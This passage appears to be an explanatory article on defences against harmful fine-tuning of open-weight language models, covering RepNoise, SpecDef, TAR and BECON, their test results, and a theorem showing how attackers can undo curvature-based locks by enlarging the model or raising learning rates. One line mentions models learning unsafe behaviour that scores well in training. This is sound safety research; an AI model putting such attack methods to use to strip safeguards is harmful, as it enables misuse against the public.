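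All of these examples came from BeaverTails, and the protection did not extend much beyond it. When the group defended a model with BeaverTails and attacked it with toxic text from another benchmark, DecodingTrust, the scores were 0.63 to 0.68. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model scored worse than the undefended one (0.63 against 0.40). Defending with DecodingTrust worked against a weak BeaverTails attack, but a stronger one reached 0.64.

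A much smaller change in the attack data was also enough to defeat the defence. HEX-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions similar to those in BeaverTails, with different sources and formatting and a few new categories, such as malware. Training on 100 of them raised the defended model's score to 0.74, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. After the group added the other 230 HEX-PHI questions to the defence, the attack failed, with a score of 0.01. RepNoise therefore generalizes to new examples and new types of harm, but only from a source the defender already has. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models because the attacker chooses the data after release, though the authors do not consider it major, since neural networks often fail on unfamiliar data.

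### Evidence that the defence is deep

The authors attribute RepNoise's success to its removal of harmful information from all the layers. They compared it with a simpler defence that only raises the error on harmful answers. That defence changed the last layers most and made harmful words less likely mainly near the end of the network, while RepNoise spread both effects across the layers.

A more direct test was to freeze some layers, so that RepNoise could not change them, and then attack the model. The table gives scores for three attacks.

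| Layers frozen during the defence | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing layers 0–10 removed the protection completely. Freezing the middle layers weakened it, and freezing layers 20–31 made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the defence depends on changes early in the network. The 0.67 for the last layer does not fit the pattern, but it may partly reflect run-to-run variation in RepNoise's results.

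The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker. The group trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a layer's activations whether a text was harmful. The probes were significantly less accurate on a model defended with RepNoise than on the original, and attacking the defended model did not restore their accuracy. But that defended model was an earlier version, with β set to 4. With β at 0.001, the setting used for the main results, the probes' average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. In the group's search for good settings, a β of 4 also let the strongest attack reach 0.65, so having less harmful information, as measured by the probes, did not go together with better resistance.

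Attacking the undefended model did not make the probes more accurate either. The authors infer that harmful fine-tuning draws on information the model already has, which supports the premise behind RepNoise. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later raised another possible explanation for why the defence works, which is that it reduces the curvature of the loss.

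### Stronger attacks and delicate settings

In the title of the paper's first version, from May 2024, the group said that representation noising "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. They softened this to "a defence mechanism against" harmful fine-tuning in the final version that October. When they presented the work in December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, they included the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" on their results slide.

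Raising the learning rate can break RepNoise. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the highest rate in the main experiments, training on 10,000 examples brought the score to 0.74. Going through the 10,000 examples twice at 8 × 10⁻⁵ or above also breaks it. An attacker needs no special knowledge of the defence to do either. When Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate in their 2026 tests, RepNoise and every other earlier defence they tried failed.

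The defence is also very sensitive to its own settings. The group tested small changes against the strongest attack in its main experiments, where the usual version scored 0.12:

| Change to the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| β of 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| β of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
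| 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed of 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |

The random seed only determines chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so a good result with one seed is weak evidence that the defence will work with another. The authors state that they used 42 because it was their standard seed, and that they did not report averages over several seeds because the defence is sensitive to the choice of seed. A developer would have to attack each defended model to find out whether the defence had worked.

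RepNoise resisted the same six attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and four smaller Qwen models, with settings tuned separately for each model. No score exceeded 0.13, but the authors note that very low scores often mean the model has stopped producing sensible text. When they asked one attacked Qwen model whether it was all right to steal corn from the roadside, it replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The main Llama 2 model also lost its fluency at two learning rates within the range of the main tests, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵. A model that breaks down under attack still counts as resistant, although this is closer to self-destruction than immunization.

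RepNoise needs paired examples, which makes the data more expensive to collect. The model must also already have a safety guard. On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, RepNoise lowered the initial score from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63.

Researchers still use RepNoise as a point of comparison, for example in *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which tests a newer defence. The RepNoise experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. In a later 2024 paper, the group concluded that attacks through reversed preference training are hard to defend against.

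## Later tests and the proved limit on slowing harmful training

Other researchers soon questioned whether RepNoise and similar defences work outside their developers' own tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the original tests can make both RepNoise and another defence, TAR, fail. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in November 2026 that four other immunization methods often fail when the attacker departs from the defender's assumptions.

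*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit behind a larger comparison, in which the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 open-weight models. The comparison included TAR and several other defences but not RepNoise, so it provides only indirect evidence about RepNoise. For each model and each of nine attacks, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacked models complied with everything but had lost most of their knowledge, which would make them little use to a criminal.

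All 21 models, including five with defences, ended up above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues also built their own defended models using seven methods, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the data was harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness under this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Harmfulness under the full-strength attack was at least 0.82 with every setting they tried.

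### The group tests RepNoise again

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published their own comparison of RepNoise with other defences. Their main test was a relearning attack, in which the defender tries to remove some knowledge from a model and the attacker fine-tunes the model to bring it back. They measured knowledge of biology relevant to weapons with a multiple-choice exam called WMDP-Bio. The table gives the average number of training steps Llama-3.1-8B needed to reach 60% accuracy on this exam.

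| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | not reached after 510 (47%) | not reached after 510 (31%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

RepNoise looks strong at the lowest learning rate, but at five times that rate, which an attacker can choose, it added only ten steps to the attack. This may overstate its effect, because the RepNoise model started at 33% accuracy and the undefended model at 48%, so the RepNoise model had to gain more accuracy.

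The 2024 tests used a different model and task. The group attacked Llama 2 and rated its answers to dangerous questions, so the new result doesn't overturn the earlier scores. But it makes it less likely that noising had removed the model's knowledge of biology, since 40 steps is very little training to relearn it. RepNoise and TAR also failed in the group's new tests of harmful fine-tuning.

Filtering dangerous biology out of the original training data was the most resistant of the earlier approaches. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the filtered model still had not reached 60% after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it took 126 steps to get there. The comparison is loose because the filtered model had a different base model.

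### Why curvature slows training

The group wanted a theory of what makes fine-tuning slow, and considered three ways a defender could slow it. The first was to place the model in a dip in the loss where training could get stuck, but such dips are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape with a little randomness. The second was to move the parameters further from the harmful ones, but a pretrained model already starts close to good parameters for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance had not worked. That left increasing the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change.

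A model with only two parameters, x and y, shows why this works. Suppose its loss is

½(Lx² + y²)

When L is large, the loss curves sharply along x and gently along y. One training step with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηL) and y by (1 − η). If η is above 2/L, x overshoots zero by more each time and the loss keeps growing, which researchers call divergence. With η = 1/L, x reaches zero in a single step, but y shrinks only by a factor of (1 − 1/L). The number of steps t that it takes to cut y a hundredfold satisfies

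(1 − 1/L)^t = 1/100, so t ≈ 4.6 L

This takes about 460 steps at L = 100 and about 46,000 at L = 10,000, even though the curvature along y is the same in both cases.

Better training methods reduce this effect but don't remove it. On bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps the best possible gradient-only method needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the square root of L. Making the curvature 10,000 times larger therefore still multiplies that number by about 100.

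### How SpecDef works

To raise the curvature of a real language model, the group changes its weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by at least one of these tables of numbers, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. The amounts are the matrix's singular values. Rosati and colleagues proved that a large singular value can force the loss to curve sharply. In simplified form, their result is

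largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

where W is the chosen weight matrix and σ₁(W) is its largest singular value. A and C represent the rest of the network, with σ(A) and σ(C) as singular values of each. The two cosines measure how well the directions in which these matrices stretch their inputs line up. If they line up badly, the cosines are close to zero and the result guarantees very little. That is one reason to inflate several singular values in several layers.

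SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α. After each of these layers, it inserts another that shrinks the corresponding directions by α. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors. But training changes each layer separately. A small change to the inserted layer now acts on inputs that may be thousands of times larger, so an ordinary training step can wreck the output. To avoid this, the attacker must lower the learning rate. SpecDef aims to force the rate below about 10⁻⁶, where many language models learn nothing because the updates are too small to have any effect.

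In most experiments, the group changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The defender has to do this only once, and applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a 2025 workshop in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, describing it as a lock on all further training.

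### What SpecDef prevents

SpecDef had almost no effect on the model's ordinary abilities. Even with α at one billion, scores on MMLU and other standard tests stayed within about one point of the original.

It also stopped the relearning attack. With α at 2,500 or more, every run diverged at all five learning rates. The group counted a run as divergent when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They treated divergence as a success for the defence, as Henderson and colleagues had for self-destructing models. An attacker who ruins a copy this way can still go back to the original download and try other settings.

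Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. The next table shows how long the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B lasted before the model reached a harmfulness score of 0.6 or diverged, with the average final score in brackets. Each result comes from three runs with different random seeds.

| Learning rate | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps (0.62) | 33 (0.67), some diverged | 13 (0.62), some diverged | 10 (0.04), all diverged |
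| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 (0.69) | 13 (0.60), some diverged | 10 (0.28), some diverged | 10 (0.02), all diverged |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 (0.65) | 13 (0.62), some diverged | 10 (0.27), some diverged | 10 (0.03), all diverged |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 (0.75) | 10 (0.25), some diverged | 10 (0.16), all diverged | 10 (0.03), all diverged |

Only the largest multiplier, one million, made every run diverge at every learning rate. At smaller multipliers, SpecDef could help the attacker. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the attacks ended after an average of 33 steps with a harmfulness score of 0.67, whereas the unprotected model took 293 steps to reach 0.62. The authors expected this, because higher curvature also produces larger gradients, which speed up training if it doesn't diverge. They intend SpecDef for use only with large multipliers. A developer who chose too small a value could release a model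 that is easier to attack than the original.

The same thing happened with gpt-oss-20b. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the attack from 580 steps to 16. A multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge at all three learning rates tested.

As its 2024 guidelines had recommended, the group tested SpecDef against training methods that take curvature into account, namely Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon was the most effective against SpecDef, but every Muon run diverged once α reached 100,000. The group also protected an image generator that had been modified to stop producing nudity. After fine-tuning to restore this ability, the protected model produced no nudity in 205 images, while an unprotected version produced 119 images with nudity. That count alone does not show whether the protected model could still make usable pictures.

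SpecDef fails the group's trainability condition because it blocks both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future versions might link particular singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only some training becomes slow.

### The limit theorem

The same paper proves that a determined attacker can undo SpecDef. Let M be the largest singular value in the protected model's weight matrices. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce it from

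M to M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger, without changing what it outputs. If M is one million, doubling the size of the model brings it down to 1,000, and tripling it brings it down to 100. The attacker can then train at a practical speed again.

The size of the attacker's model therefore grows linearly with k, but k grows slowly as the defender makes the lock stronger. To bring the largest singular value down to 100, the attacker has to make the model three times as large when M is one million and six times as large when M is one trillion. Making the lock a million times stronger therefore only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs.

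The group measured this overhead on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters. Treating all its layers with SpecDef more than doubled its size to 876 million parameters, so the defence adds overhead for the developer too. To undo the defence, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model about fourfold for α = 100,000, sixfold for one million and tenfold for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This is a nuisance for the attacker, but it takes far fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. The extra memory would matter more for a model that already fills a large computer cluster.

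A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef to any method that increases curvature without limit. Under common assumptions about the data and the network, a defender can do this only by changing the weight matrices, which leaves the method open to the same attack. The authors conclude that no defence that works by slowing convergence can guarantee security. Defences that flatten the loss instead, as RepNoise may do, are even easier to defeat.

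The theorem doesn't cover every possible protection for open-weight models. Filtering the original training data, for example, does not depend on slowing later training. The authors suggest looking into hardware that checks which software is running, and encryption that allows only approved computations, but they have not shown that either would work for open-weight models.

### Safety against accidents, security against attackers

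Rosati and colleagues respond to their theorem by distinguishing safety, meaning protection when nobody is trying to break the defence, from security, meaning protection against people who are. They think slowing convergence can help with safety, for example by making a company less likely to remove a model's refusals by accident when fine-tuning it on harmless data. It may also stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that earns high scores during training.

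They claim much less about security. A higher training cost may deter people with little skill or money, but they say it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. SpecDef also leaves the model open to jailbreaks and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the original model's answers.

Qi and colleagues had made a similar distinction between average-case safety and worst-case security. They compared a defence to a residential safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know which attack the safe can resist and for how long. A claim that a model withstands a certain number of training steps is useful in the same way if it also states the learning rates and the attacker's other options.

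SpecDef prevents accidents during fine-tuning mainly by blocking fine-tuning itself, which weakens the case for it as a safety measure. The company in the example would preserve the model's refusals but fail to adapt the model.

### Scaling up and newer methods

The group is continuing with both approaches. Rudzicz's 2026 award from Amazon is for "Scalable Noising & Weight-Locking", which matches RepNoise and the group's 2025 description of SpecDef as a lock. The award comes from a $110 million programme that gives university researchers credits to use Amazon's chips and a contact at the company for advice. Amazon asked for proposals in autumn 2025, before the group published its limit theorem. More computing power would let the group test larger models and more random seeds, but the theorem's limit would still apply.

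Other researchers are trying to slow harmful training while leaving harmless training possible. In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues introduced a method called BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They argue that high curvature alone is not enough, because training can still progress quickly if the harmful loss is steep near the released parameters. BECON therefore also tries to place the model on a plateau, where a small step in the harmful direction barely lowers the loss. In a test in which 20% of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9% of answers harmful. Adding BECON's curvature part reduced this to 20.1%, adding its plateau part reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

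Nguyen and colleagues tested resistance, ordinary ability and trainability, following the group's conditions. They also compared BECON with RepNoise on Llama-2-7B, using harmful data from BeaverTails, the dataset the group had used in 2024. The table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful after the attack.

| Attack setting | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
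| 5 passes through the data | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 passes | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 passes | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 passes | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Learning rate of 10⁻⁴ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| Learning rate of 10⁻³ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

RepNoise did better here than in the group's own relearning test. BECON was clearly ahead against weak attacks, but RepNoise resisted several medium-strength ones better, including 20 passes through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Against the strongest attacks, all three defences scored similarly.

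A model protected with BECON remained much more trainable than one protected with SpecDef. It learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews about as well as the original model and did better at sorting news articles by topic, but after training on school mathematics it scored 16.0%, compared with 18.2% for the original. It also lost about four points on two tests of general ability. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. They suggest that the similar scores under the strongest attacks reflect a limit shared by current defences, citing the group's theorem.
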